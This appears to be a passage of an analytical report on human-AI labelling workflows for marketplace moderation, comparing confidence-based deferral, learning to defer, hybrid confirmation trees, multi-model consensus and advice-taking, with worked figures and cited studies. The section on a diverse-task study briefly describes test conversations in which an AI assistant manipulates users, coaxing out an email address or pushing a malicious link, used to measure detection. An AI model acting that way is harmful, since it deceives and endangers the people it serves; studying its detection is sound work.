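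Real reviewers do better on some listings than others, so a threshold on the AI's confidence can defer the wrong ones. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right about one listing and a person has 50%, while for another listing the AI has 75% and the person has 95%. A threshold of 70% sends the person the first listing, where the AI is more accurate, and keeps the second, where the person is more accurate. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that when people can take only a limited share of the items, the best policy defers those where the AI's expected loss exceeds the person's by the most, up to that limit.

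### Deferral in the worked case

If the AI's confidence separates hard listings from easy ones perfectly, deferral reaches 87.6% accuracy, with the AI labeling every easy listing and people labeling every hard one. This takes 0.2 human labels per listing, while the AI alone takes none and reaches 85%. For 1,000 listings, the 200 reviews take 6.7 hours and add 26 correct labels, or 3.9 per hour. That is about three times the hourly gain from having people label everything and settling three quarters of the disagreements correctly.

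The gain is fragile, as changing one assumption at a time shows:

| Assumption | Correct labels per 1,000 listings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 850 | 85.0% |
| People get exactly the 200 hard listings | 876 | 87.6% |
| People get 150 hard listings and 50 easy ones | 865 | 86.5% |
| People get 200 listings at random | 840 | 84.0% |
| AI is highly confident in half of its errors on hard listings | 846 | 84.6% |
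| People label only 57% of hard listings correctly | 850 | 85.0% |
| People label only 50% of hard listings correctly | 836 | 83.6% |

The combination can match the AI alone only if at least 42% of the listings sent to people are hard.

When the AI is confident but wrong, the listing never reaches a person who could correct it. The AI mislabels 86 of the 200 hard listings. If it is highly confident about 43 of those errors, people review the other 157 hard listings. They label 110 of these correctly, while the AI would have labelled 114 correctly, so the marketplace pays for 157 reviews and gets slightly worse labels than the AI would have produced alone.

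Good calibration doesn't prevent this. An AI that reported 85% confidence on every listing would be perfectly calibrated, but the marketplace couldn't use that confidence to choose which listings to send to a person.

### Familiar objects and unfamiliar birds

How well people do on the deferred items depends on the task. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested a mixture of deferral and oversight on photographs of everyday things and of 200 bird species. The system accepted the AI's confident labels automatically. For the rest, people saw the AI's label and confidence, usually with an explanation, and decided whether the label was right.

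Across four classifiers, deferral raised average accuracy on everyday images from 85.83% to 87.94%. On birds it went from 86.78% to 86.80%. The results for one of the classifiers show how the threshold matters:

| Images | Threshold | Share the AI handled | AI's accuracy on its share | People's accuracy on the rest | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 30% | 91.9% | 87.1% | 89.3% | 87.3% |
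| Everyday | 50% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 79.2% | 88.9% |
| Everyday | 70% | 65.0% | 96.2% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Everyday | 95% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| Birds | 30% | 96.5% | 87.0% | 69.7% | 86.4% |
| Birds | 45% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 58.7% | 86.9% |
| Birds | 70% | 58.0% | 97.9% | 58.2% | 81.2% |
| Birds | 95% | 19.6% | 99.4% | 64.5% | 71.4% |

Raising the confidence threshold makes the AI look more accurate, because the system keeps only the labels with the highest confidence. Beyond a certain point, though, it sends people images that the AI would have labelled correctly. A project that reports only the accuracy of its automatic labels can therefore appear to improve while the whole system gets worse.

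The difference between everyday images and birds is less certain than the averages suggest. Half of the AI's labels in the human test were wrong, compared with about 15% to 18% in normal use, and the calculation apparently didn't adjust for this. On birds, people were much better at accepting correct labels than at rejecting wrong ones, so they would probably do better on a normal mix than they did in the test.

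### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

Setting a threshold leaves the classifier unchanged. In learning to defer, a developer instead trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, using examples that have both a correct label and a label from the person who will receive the deferred items.

Mozannar and Sontag do this by treating "defer" as an extra label. For each listing, the model divides its probability among "allowed", "prohibited" and "defer". If $y$ is the correct label and $m$ is the person's, training minimises

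$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the correct label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples the person classified correctly, since $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 for those and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss with a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data gives the best possible rule when there is no extra penalty for deferring.

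In the worked case, such a model would end up with these probabilities:

| | AI's preferred label | Other label | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy listing | 50% | 4% | 45% |
| Hard listing | 34% | 25% | 41% |

Each of the three is the chance that the label, or the person, is right, divided by $1 + h$ so that they add up to 100%. "Defer" is therefore the largest only when the person is more likely to be right than the AI's preferred label.

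Training the two parts together matters because the best classifier for a team may be less accurate alone. Suppose the marketplace can retrain its AI to label 94% of easy listings correctly instead of 92%, but its accuracy on hard ones falls from 57% to 47%. Alone, the new version is slightly worse, at 84.6%. But if people label the hard listings, the combined accuracy rises from 87.6% to 89.2%, because the AI labels only the easy listings, where it has improved.

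Mozannar and Sontag describe a case in which the difference is larger. The data contain two groups, and the classifier can only separate categories with a straight line. A person labels the larger group perfectly. Training the classifier on all the data produces a compromise line that separates the categories badly in both groups. If training instead focuses on the smaller group, and the deferral rule sends the larger one to the person, the classifier and the person both label their groups well.

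Okati and colleagues explain when this happens. Training stops when no small change to the weights would reduce the average error, which means that the adjustments favoured by different examples cancel out. If people take over some examples, the adjustments favoured by the rest may no longer cancel, so the classifier can improve by changing its weights. Their training method repeats this process:

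1. Train the model on all the examples.
2. Rank the examples by how much larger the model's loss is than the person's, and assign those at the top to people, up to the permitted share.
3. Retrain the model on the remaining examples, then rank all of them again.

Under certain mathematical conditions, each round improves the combined result. The ranking uses the correct labels, which new listings don't have, so the last step is to train a second model to predict which listings the ranking would have assigned to people.

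These advantages should shrink as models become more capable, because a model that can fit both groups well doesn't have to lose accuracy on one to gain it on the other. Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains when data or model capacity is limited. Both methods also require data on how people label the training examples. If the reviewers change, the deferral rule may be wrong for the new ones.

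### Later versions of learning to defer

Later researchers mostly kept the idea and changed the loss or the setting. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes losses based on separate yes-or-no decisions for each option, and methods that choose among several experts. Some of this work is two-stage, meaning it leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains only the deferral rule. This is more practical for a marketplace using a commercial LLM, because the marketplace usually can't change the model's weights.

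The 2020 guarantee assumes that the developer can choose from every possible model. When the choice is restricted to one family of models, minimising the 2020 loss can miss a classifier and rule that together make no errors, even if the family contains such a pair. Newer losses are designed to find that pair, a property called realizable consistency.

More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses limited budgets for consulting experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers systems that keep learning while the available experts change. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for filling in experts' missing training labels and controlling each expert's workload. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) seeks alternatives to treating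 each expert as an extra label. For a marketplace with a large pool of reviewers, these extensions are probably more useful than a slightly better rule for a single hypothetical reviewer.

### A test across diverse tasks

Most studies of deferral use a single narrow task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral on questions from nine collections covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long reading passages and deception. In the deception tasks, people and the AI read conversations and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

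GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer. They also recruited 420 people online, had three to five of them attempt each question, and took the majority answer. They left out one collection of questions on which the AI scored 98%. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence scores and set thresholds, and tested on the other 952.

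They compared three routing rules:

- Use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
- Use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the human confidence is above another.
- Use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than the human confidence.

The last two need a human answer before they can decide whether to use it, so they save no human time.

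The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions and people on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting a difference that small, so it can't show whether the gain was real. Picking the right answer whenever either the AI or the person had it would have given 77.8%.

The AI's average confidence in each group of questions helps explain why routing did so little:

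| | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 77% |
| Only people right | 85 | 65% |
| Both wrong | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. The rules sent people only 9 of the 85 questions on which they could have corrected the AI. The AI was too confident about the other 76, with an average confidence of 70%. Even the best single threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5%.

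On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence scores contained almost no information about which answers were right. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, so recalibration can't fix the problem. Yet these tasks made up 19% of the test and included a third of the questions that only people got right.

The kind of question may be a better guide than confidence for choosing which items to send to a person. In one deception collection, people caught manipulation such as coaxing someone to reveal an email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In the fact-finding collection, each of the 12 questions that only people got right needed one simple search. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after seeing the answers, and some involve only a few questions, so the patterns need testing on new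 questions.

### Helping people with the low-confidence questions

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance would help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They took roughly the bottom tenth of each collection, except for one where they took the bottom fifth, which left 122 test questions. The AI answered 37.7% of them correctly, while people working alone answered 28.4% correctly, so deferring each question to one person would have made the results worse.

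One form of assistance showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered each one. People had to answer any subtask on which the AI was less than 80% confident, and the AI then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

| | AI originally right (46 questions) | AI originally wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
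|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| With two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| With subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The two suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI had been right, and by 5.3 points when it had been wrong. The second increase could easily have been due to chance. With the suggestions, people roughly matched the AI, mostly by adopting its correct answers, which the system already had without human help. They adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI had been wrong.

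Splitting questions into subtasks made no clear difference in either group. The paper's introduction says that both forms of assistance improved human accuracy, but in its detailed results, people using subtasks were slightly less accurate than people working alone. The effect varied widely by question type. On the 20 fact-finding questions, majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, because people could look up each missing fact separately. On the 17 deception questions, it fell to zero. In one conversation, an assistant tried to get someone to click a malicious link, but the AI split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was suspicious.

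The participants were not specialists, many of the questions were written for experts, and GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025. A marketplace using trained reviewers might do better, but it would be unwise to assume so without measuring their accuracy on the listings it plans to defer to them.

### Routing by confidence and disagreement

If one AI's confidence is a poor guide, the confidence of several AIs might be a better one. *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) used four LLMs to rate the multiple-choice questions that search engines show when a query is ambiguous. Each model gave a rating from 1 to 5 and a confidence score. The workflow accepted the majority rating if the models' average confidence was high enough and their confidence scores were close together. Otherwise, it sent the rating to a person.

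Tavakoli and Zamani treat the spread in the models' confidence as a sign of disagreement, but it is an indirect one. If four models gave four different ratings with equal confidence, the spread would be zero even though they disagreed.

To set the two limits, they tried many combinations on a tenth of the data that people had already rated, looking for the one that saved the most human work while keeping a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with the human ratings. For preference ratings, the workflow ended up requiring an average confidence of 90% and a standard deviation of at most 14 points.

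| Rating | Human ratings saved | Weighted kappa of the final ratings with the crowd | Accepted AI ratings that matched the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference among questions | 45% | 0.76 | about 49% |
| Overall quality | 26% | 0.78 | about 47% |
| Coverage of the query | 26% | 0.84 | about 29% |
| Diversity of the options | 24% | 0.85 | about 32% |
| Order of the options | 30% | 0.79 | about 40% |

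The kappas are less reassuring than they look because the researchers simulated human review by inserting existing crowd ratings, then compared the final ratings with those same crowd ratings. Every rating sent to a person was therefore correct by definition. All the errors must have been among the ratings the workflow accepted automatically, so the last column can be calculated from the published counts. For preferences, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings differed from the crowd's, all of them among the roughly 465 accepted automatically.

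The coverage result is poor, even though many of the mismatched ratings differed by only one point and crowd workers would not always agree with each other either. GPT-4o alone matched the crowd on about 36% of all the coverage ratings, so the ratings the workflow accepted were less reliable than that model's ratings overall. The savings are also slightly smaller than they appear, at about 22% to 41%, because people must first rate the tenth of the data used to set the limits.

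The marketplace can also have experts check a random sample of the listings that the AI labelled confidently, because checking only the deferred listings would never reveal a confident error.

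## Independent human and AI labels, with a second person to settle disagreements

Where deferral relies on the AI's confidence, the hybrid confirmation tree relies on disagreement. It can therefore catch a confident mistake, but a person has to label every item. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed the method and tried it on skin lesions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out its accuracy and cost. For a marketplace listing, it has three steps:

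1. The AI and a reviewer each label the listing without seeing the other's label.
2. If the two labels match, that label is final.
3. If they differ, a second reviewer labels the listing, and the second reviewer's label is final.

When there are only two labels, the second reviewer must agree with either the AI or the first reviewer. The tree is therefore a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that it skips the second reviewer when the first reviewer and the AI agree, because a third vote couldn't change the result. At least one person has always chosen the final label, which may matter where the law requires a person to approve each decision. With three or more labels, the second reviewer might choose one that neither the first reviewer nor the AI chose, and the marketplace would need a rule for that.

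### Accuracy and cost

Suppose each reviewer is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and all their errors are independent. The final label is correct in three cases:

- The AI and the first reviewer are both right, with probability $ha$.
- The first reviewer is right, the AI is wrong and the second reviewer is right, with probability $h(1-a)h$.
- The first reviewer is wrong, the AI is right and the second reviewer is right, with probability $(1-h)ah$.

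Adding these gives

$$\text{accuracy of the tree} = h^2 + 2ha(1-h)$$

If a third person replaces the AI, $a$ becomes $h$, so a majority vote of three people has accuracy $h^2 + 2h^2(1-h)$. The tree's accuracy minus the vote's is $2h(1-h)(a-h)$. Unless people are always right or always wrong, the tree is therefore at least as accurate as the vote exactly when $a \ge h$.

The tree always uses one human label and needs another when the AI and the first reviewer disagree. A human vote that stops at two matching labels always uses two and needs a third when they differ. The average numbers of human labels per listing are

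$$\text{tree: } 1 + h(1-a) + a(1-h) \qquad \text{human vote: } 2 + 2h(1-h)$$

With $h = 0.80$ and $a = 0.85$, the tree is 91.2% accurate and uses 1.29 human labels per listing. A majority vote of three people is 89.6% accurate and uses 2.32, so the tree is slightly more accurate and needs 44% fewer human labels.

The order of the votes affects only the workload. If both people labelled every listing and the AI broke ties, accuracy would still be 91.2%, but each listing would take two human labels. The same applies to the order of the two people. Suppose one reviewer is 70% accurate and an expert is 90% accurate. With the same AI, the tree is 91.9% accurate whichever person goes first, but the expert labels every listing when going first and only 36% when going second. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, suggest keeping scarce experts for the second position.

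Beating the AI alone is harder than beating a human vote. The tree overturns the AI's label only when both people choose the other one. In this example, two people correctly overrule the AI on 9.6% of listings and wrongly overrule it on 3.4%, which is how accuracy rises from 85% to 91.2%. The tree stops being worthwhile on accuracy alone when

$$a > \frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}$$

For people who are 80% accurate, that happens once the AI is more than 94.1% accurate.

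These figures treat every listing as equally difficult. Separating easy and hard listings, as in the worked case, gives:

| | Easy listings | Hard listings | All listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| One person | 82.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Tree | 94.6% | 72.9% | 90.3% |
| Vote of three people | 91.9% | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| Human labels per listing, tree | 1.23 | 1.47 | 1.28 |
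| Human labels per listing, vote | 2.29 | 2.42 | 2.32 |

The tree's accuracy falls from 91.2% to 90.3% because people and the AI now tend to fail on the same hard listings. The AI is less accurate than a person on those listings, so its vote helps less than a third person's would. On hard listings, the tree is only 2.9 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, while using almost 50% more labels. If the marketplace could recognise hard listings in advance, it could send those to three people and use the tree for the rest, which would reach 91.4% accuracy with 1.47 labels per listing.

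Perfect deferral reached 87.6% accuracy with 0.2 human labels per listing. For every 1,000 listings, the tree produces 27 more correct labels than perfect deferral but needs 1,076 more human labels, or about 40 for each extra correct one. The tree's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which listings are hard.

### The tree on six existing datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on judgements that people and machines had already made. For each item, they took every pair of people, inserted the machine's label between them and recorded the tree's answer. They did the same with many three-person groups.

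| Task | Items | People | Tree's gain over a three-person vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
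| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human labels than the vote. It even beat majority votes of 15 people in every dataset. Berger and colleagues had set the machine's threshold for choosing a label to suit the tree, which could have made the tree look better than it was, but the differences remained when they chose the threshold on some items and tested it on others.

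However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The tree departs from the machine only when two people disagree with it, so those pairs must have been wrong more often than right. Much of the gain over the human votes therefore came from adding a machine that was more accurate than the people. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the machine alone.

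This result is less favourable than the one in *Confirmation trees*, where the tree outperformed both the experts and the algorithm on skin lesions. The machines were also not especially advanced. Rearrests were predicted with a simple formula using a defendant's age and number of earlier offences, and the ForecastBench questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. With newer models, people might reduce accuracy more.

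### Why a second person may not help

If errors were independent, two people who were each 80% accurate would be a useful check on any machine less than 94% accurate. Shared errors make that check much weaker. Berger and colleagues modelled this by treating the first person as an "opinion leader". With some probability, the machine or another person copies whether the leader is right or wrong, and otherwise judges independently. The copying is only a mathematical way to correlate the errors, since nobody in the tree sees anyone else's label until all the labels have been submitted.

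The figures below come from applying their formulas to people who are 80% accurate and an AI that is 85% accurate. Kappa here measures agreement on which items each side gets right, so 0 means that the two sides' errors are independent.

| Kappa between people | Kappa between a person and the AI | Tree | Vote of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 87.6% | 86.1% |
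| 0.4 | 0.2 | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 83.8% | 81.5% |

The tree beats the human vote in every row, but in the last two it is less accurate than the AI alone. Correlation between people matters because the second reviewer tends to repeat the first's mistakes. In five of the six real datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the AI. In all six, the tree was more accurate than the human vote and less accurate than the AI, as the model predicted.

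The second person's choices show the same problem in *Beyond AI advice*, where Berger and colleagues used ten datasets to compare the tree with showing people the AI's label. The AI and the first person disagreed on about a third of items. On those items, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its label only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were independent, the two rates would have been equal. Items that mislead an AI seem to be hard for people too, even when the first person gets them right.

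Those averages imply that the second person settled about 62% of disagreements correctly. The AI was also right in about 62% of them, so always using its label would have worked about as well. In the worked case, by contrast, the second reviewer settles 78% correctly. The results varied between datasets, and the tree beat the AI in some.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

So far, both kinds of error have counted equally. A marketplace may care much more about missing a dangerous product than about blocking a harmless one, and how it combines its reviewers' decisions affects which mistake it makes more often. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed this problem for organisations that accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, each level must approve a project before it goes to the next, and the project needs every level's approval. In a polyarchy, one approval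 is enough.

A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the reverse. If the decision is whether to prohibit a marketplace listing, rather than whether to approve a project, a two-person hierarchy blocks the listing only when both reviewers vote to prohibit it, while a polyarchy blocks it when either does. The names would swap if the reviewers voted on whether to publish the listing instead.

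In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees, in which every member judges every project and a set number must approve. A two-person hierarchy accepts the same projects as a two-person committee that requires unanimity, but it costs less to run because the second person never reviews projects the first has rejected.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 listings break the rules, and each reviewer catches 80% of those and wrongly prohibits 10% of the rest. If all errors are independent, these arrangements give:

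| Arrangement | Prohibited listings missed | Permitted listings blocked | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Hierarchy of two | 36 | 9 | 1,170 |
| Polyarchy of two | 4 | 171 | 1,830 |
| Vote of three people | 10 | 25 | 2,194 |
| Tree, cautious AI | 17 | 11 | 1,141 |
| Tree, strict AI | 6 | 41 | 1,257 |

The cautious AI catches 60% of prohibited listings and flags 1% of permitted ones. The strict AI catches 95% and flags 20%. Both could be the same model with different thresholds for prohibiting a listing, so the marketplace can change the balance of errors without retraining its reviewers. If the AI prohibits everything, either reviewer can block a listing alone, and the tree becomes a polyarchy. If it prohibits nothing, both reviewers must agree to block a listing, and the tree becomes a hierarchy.

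Berger and colleagues found that moving the threshold gave a range of such trade-offs in all six datasets. In each dataset, at least one threshold produced fewer errors of both kinds than a three-person vote.

Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is best for a committee if its members make both kinds of error equally often and a randomly chosen project would break even on average. The committee should require fewer approvals if the projects are better or its members rarely approve bad ones. Majority rule can still be best over a wide range of conditions. With three reviewers like those in the table, it is best when missing a prohibited listing is between about 0.6 and 23 times as bad as blocking a permitted one. Above that range, one vote to prohibit should be enough, and below it, all three reviewers should have to agree to prohibit.

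### Letting AI models disagree first

The tree still needs a person for every item. Fewer items need a person if several AI models label each one and people see only those the models disagree on. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to decide which clinical trials belonged in a review of research. Five copies of one LLM labelled each trial "yes", "no" or "maybe". Four of them had different roles in their prompts, such as strict regulator or experienced cancer doctor. If the five copies disagreed, another model asked follow-up questions and they labelled the trial again, for up to three rounds.

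The main test used more than 2,200 lung cancer trials, of which three reviewers had judged 213 eligible. Ren and colleagues ran each version of the system 30 times. In every version, a person decided whether a trial was eligible when the system's final answer was "maybe".

| Model | One copy | Five copies, majority vote | Five copies, a person settles disagreements | Trials sent to a person in the last version |
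|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 44 |
| HopeAI's version of Gemma 4 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 25 |

The DeepSeek result is a good argument for using disagreement to choose which trials a person checks. Disagreement among several copies apparently found mistakes much better than one copy's own doubts did. A single copy, answering "maybe" when in doubt, also sent about 150 trials to a person, but left around five times as many errors as the several copies did.

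Results varied little between runs, even with a single copy. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 30 runs was at most 0.2 percentage points in every version. The average kappa among the first ten runs of the five-copy systems was above 0.95. Single copies of Gemini and Gemma were at least as stable in accuracy as the five-copy versions, although Ren and colleagues credit their system with improving stability.

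Results varied more in a smaller test on 98 bowel cancer trials, which also measured human time. With five copies of a model and a person settling disagreements, accuracy was 97.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.6% for GPT-5.1 and 96.2% for DeepSeek, 1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than with one copy. The two runs that differed most for each model gave the same result for 91%, 90% and 87% of trials, respectively. A move from "yes" to unresolved counts as a different result, so these figures partly measure how often the system would refer a trial to a person.

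Settling the disagreements took 4% to 13% of the time two people needed to review all the trials, and they were only 90.8% accurate. This was also about 3 to 12 times as long as handling the unclear answers from one copy took. A person settled the disagreements once, and the researchers reused those decisions in all 30 runs. The reported variation therefore leaves out any inconsistency in the person's decisions, and a live system would probably vary more.

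When the items people want are rare, a large share of them can be among the records on which labellers disagree. Ren and colleagues also used the system to update a published review, this time with five copies of Gemini and one of DeepSeek. The models agreed on 1,684 of 1,784 trial records and labelled 14 of them "yes". Two people then found 24 eligible trials among the 100 disagreements. Nearly two thirds of the 38 eligible trials were therefore in the 6% of records on which the models disagreed.

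### When every model makes the same mistake

No one reviews an item on which all the models agree, so a shared mistake stays in the results. In the lung cancer test, the five copies of Gemini and the person mislabelled about 60 trials, compared with about 69 for a single copy. People had settled every disagreement, so the remaining errors must have come from unanimous wrong labels or from the people themselves. The reference labels may also contain mistakes, since the three reviewers often disagreed before discussing the trials. Even so, the different roles in the prompts seem to have done little to vary Gemini's errors.

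Using models from different developers should help, though it doesn't remove the problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, combined GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to classify computer code. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed or their confidence was too low. The tasks ranged from recognising one programming language to naming new categories for code that didn't fit the existing ones.

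| Task | Best single model | Combined system | Share sent to people | Error rate when the models fully agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it JavaScript? | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Is it for web development? | 92.9% | 95.5% | 7% | 4.8% |
| Which of five types is it? | 85.7% | 94.1% | 33% | 8.5% |
| What new category does it need? | 45.2% | 85.5% | 67% | 16.4% |

The models sent more work to people as the tasks got harder, but the labels they agreed on also got worse. For the new categories, about one in six of those labels was wrong. The estimates for the two hardest tasks are rough, and some results are inconsistent. For example, the reported accuracies of the automatic and human-reviewed labels for new categories would average about 92%, well above the stated 85.5%.

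Yuan and colleagues also showed reviewers the models' labels and reasoning, so the human labels weren't independent. The developers who created the reference labels could use AI tools, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

Shared errors can make such a system look better on the measures that are easiest to collect. Imagine three AIs that each label 85% of listings correctly, with a reviewer who is right about 80% of their disagreements:

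| | Independent errors | All three wrong on the same 10% of listings |
|---|---|---|
| Listings sent to the reviewer | 38% | 14% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.5% | 11.7% |
| Final accuracy | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Final accuracy with a perfect reviewer | 99.7% | 90.0% |

In the right-hand column, the AIs agree more often and the reviewer has much less to do, but the final labels are less accurate. A marketplace that tracked only agreement and review time might conclude that the system had improved. Hiring better reviewers couldn't raise accuracy above 90%, because the listings that all three AIs mislabel never reach a reviewer.

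The hybrid confirmation tree can catch some of those errors because a person labels each listing before anyone knows whether the AI is right. The marketplace could save labour by using the tree only for the kinds of listing where its models often agree on the wrong label. It could identify those kinds through blind checks on a sample of the unanimous cases.

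## A person who decides after seeing the AI's label

The hybrid confirmation tree needs two people for some listings, and both must answer before seeing the AI's label. In a simpler and more common arrangement, one reviewer sees the AI's label and then makes the final decision. That decision is not an independent opinion, because the AI's label has influenced it.

### When the reviewer switches

Suppose the reviewer forms an opinion about a listing and then sees the AI's label. If the two match, the reviewer keeps that label. If they differ, the reviewer either stays put or switches. Let $r$ be the chance of switching when only the AI is right, and $w$ the chance of switching when only the AI is wrong. In the worked case, both are right on 68.7% of listings, only the person on 11.3% and only the AI on 16.3%, so

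$$\text{accuracy} = 0.687 + 0.113(1-w) + 0.163r$$

| Reviewer | $r$ | $w$ | Disagreements in which the reviewer switches | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Can't tell good advice from bad | 60% | 60% | 60% | 83.0% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Tells them apart fairly well | 80% | 40% | 64% | 88.5% |
| Tells them apart perfectly | 100% | 0% | 59% | 96.3% |

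A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad has $r = w$ and does best by copying the AI every time. To beat the AI, a reviewer must reject its label on more listings where it is wrong than where it is right, which means $0.113(1-w)$ must exceed $0.163(1-r)$.

Researchers call the two ways of failing over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), over-reliance means switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A common measure is how often people change their initial answer to the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". This measure can't distinguish the two failures. In the table, the reviewer with no discernment and the one with perfect discernment switch almost equally often, but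 their accuracies differ by 13 points.

Showing the label also makes agreement between the reviewer and the AI less informative. In the worked case, when the two label separately, they agree on 72% of listings, and 95% of those labels are right. With advice and a 60% switching rate, the final label matches the AI's on 89% of listings. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would think things had improved, but only 88% of the matching labels are right.

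Adding reviewers won't fix this if they all see the same label, and taking a majority vote can make it worse. The AI mislabels 150 listings an hour. A majority vote of three people who hadn't seen its labels would correct about 126 of them. If all three see the label, and each abandons a correct opinion 60% of the time, the vote corrects only about 33, fewer than the 45 that a single reviewer who sees the label would correct.

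### How people respond to advice, and how the tree compares

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues estimated the two switching rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The doctors in the seven clinical datasets from Campagner and colleagues were similarly reluctant to change their answers.

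Put into the worked case, those rates give 83.3%, which is better than the person alone and worse than the AI. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible reasons for a result like this. People may be bad at telling good advice from bad, or they may just be reluctant to switch. Discernment is the gap between the two rates after converting each into a $z$ value, as with the accuracies earlier:

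$$d' = z(r) - z(w)$$

Rates of 34% and 20% give a $d'$ of about 0.43, where 0 would mean no discernment. A reviewer with the same $d'$ who was much more willing to switch could accept 86% of the correct advice and 74% of the wrong advice. That reviewer would reach 85.6% in the worked case, just above the AI. So reluctance to switch explains most of the shortfall against the AI, but removing it would improve very little on using the AI alone. A large gain requires better discernment; for example, a $d'$ of about 1.1 is needed to reach the 88.5% in the table.

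The hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. The tree did 10 points better on items the AI got right and 12 points worse on items the AI got wrong. It did worse on the latter because advised people who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answers, while the tree's second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

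This comparison somewhat favours the tree, because the tree used a second person on 22% to 49% of items, depending on the dataset, while advice always used one. Berger and colleagues also assembled the tree's answers from judgements that people had already made, so the study does not show that a working team would get the same results.

The tree's results also depend on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 8 points better in the tree than with advice, and the most accurate third did about 2 points better. But when the second person came from the least accurate third, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice.

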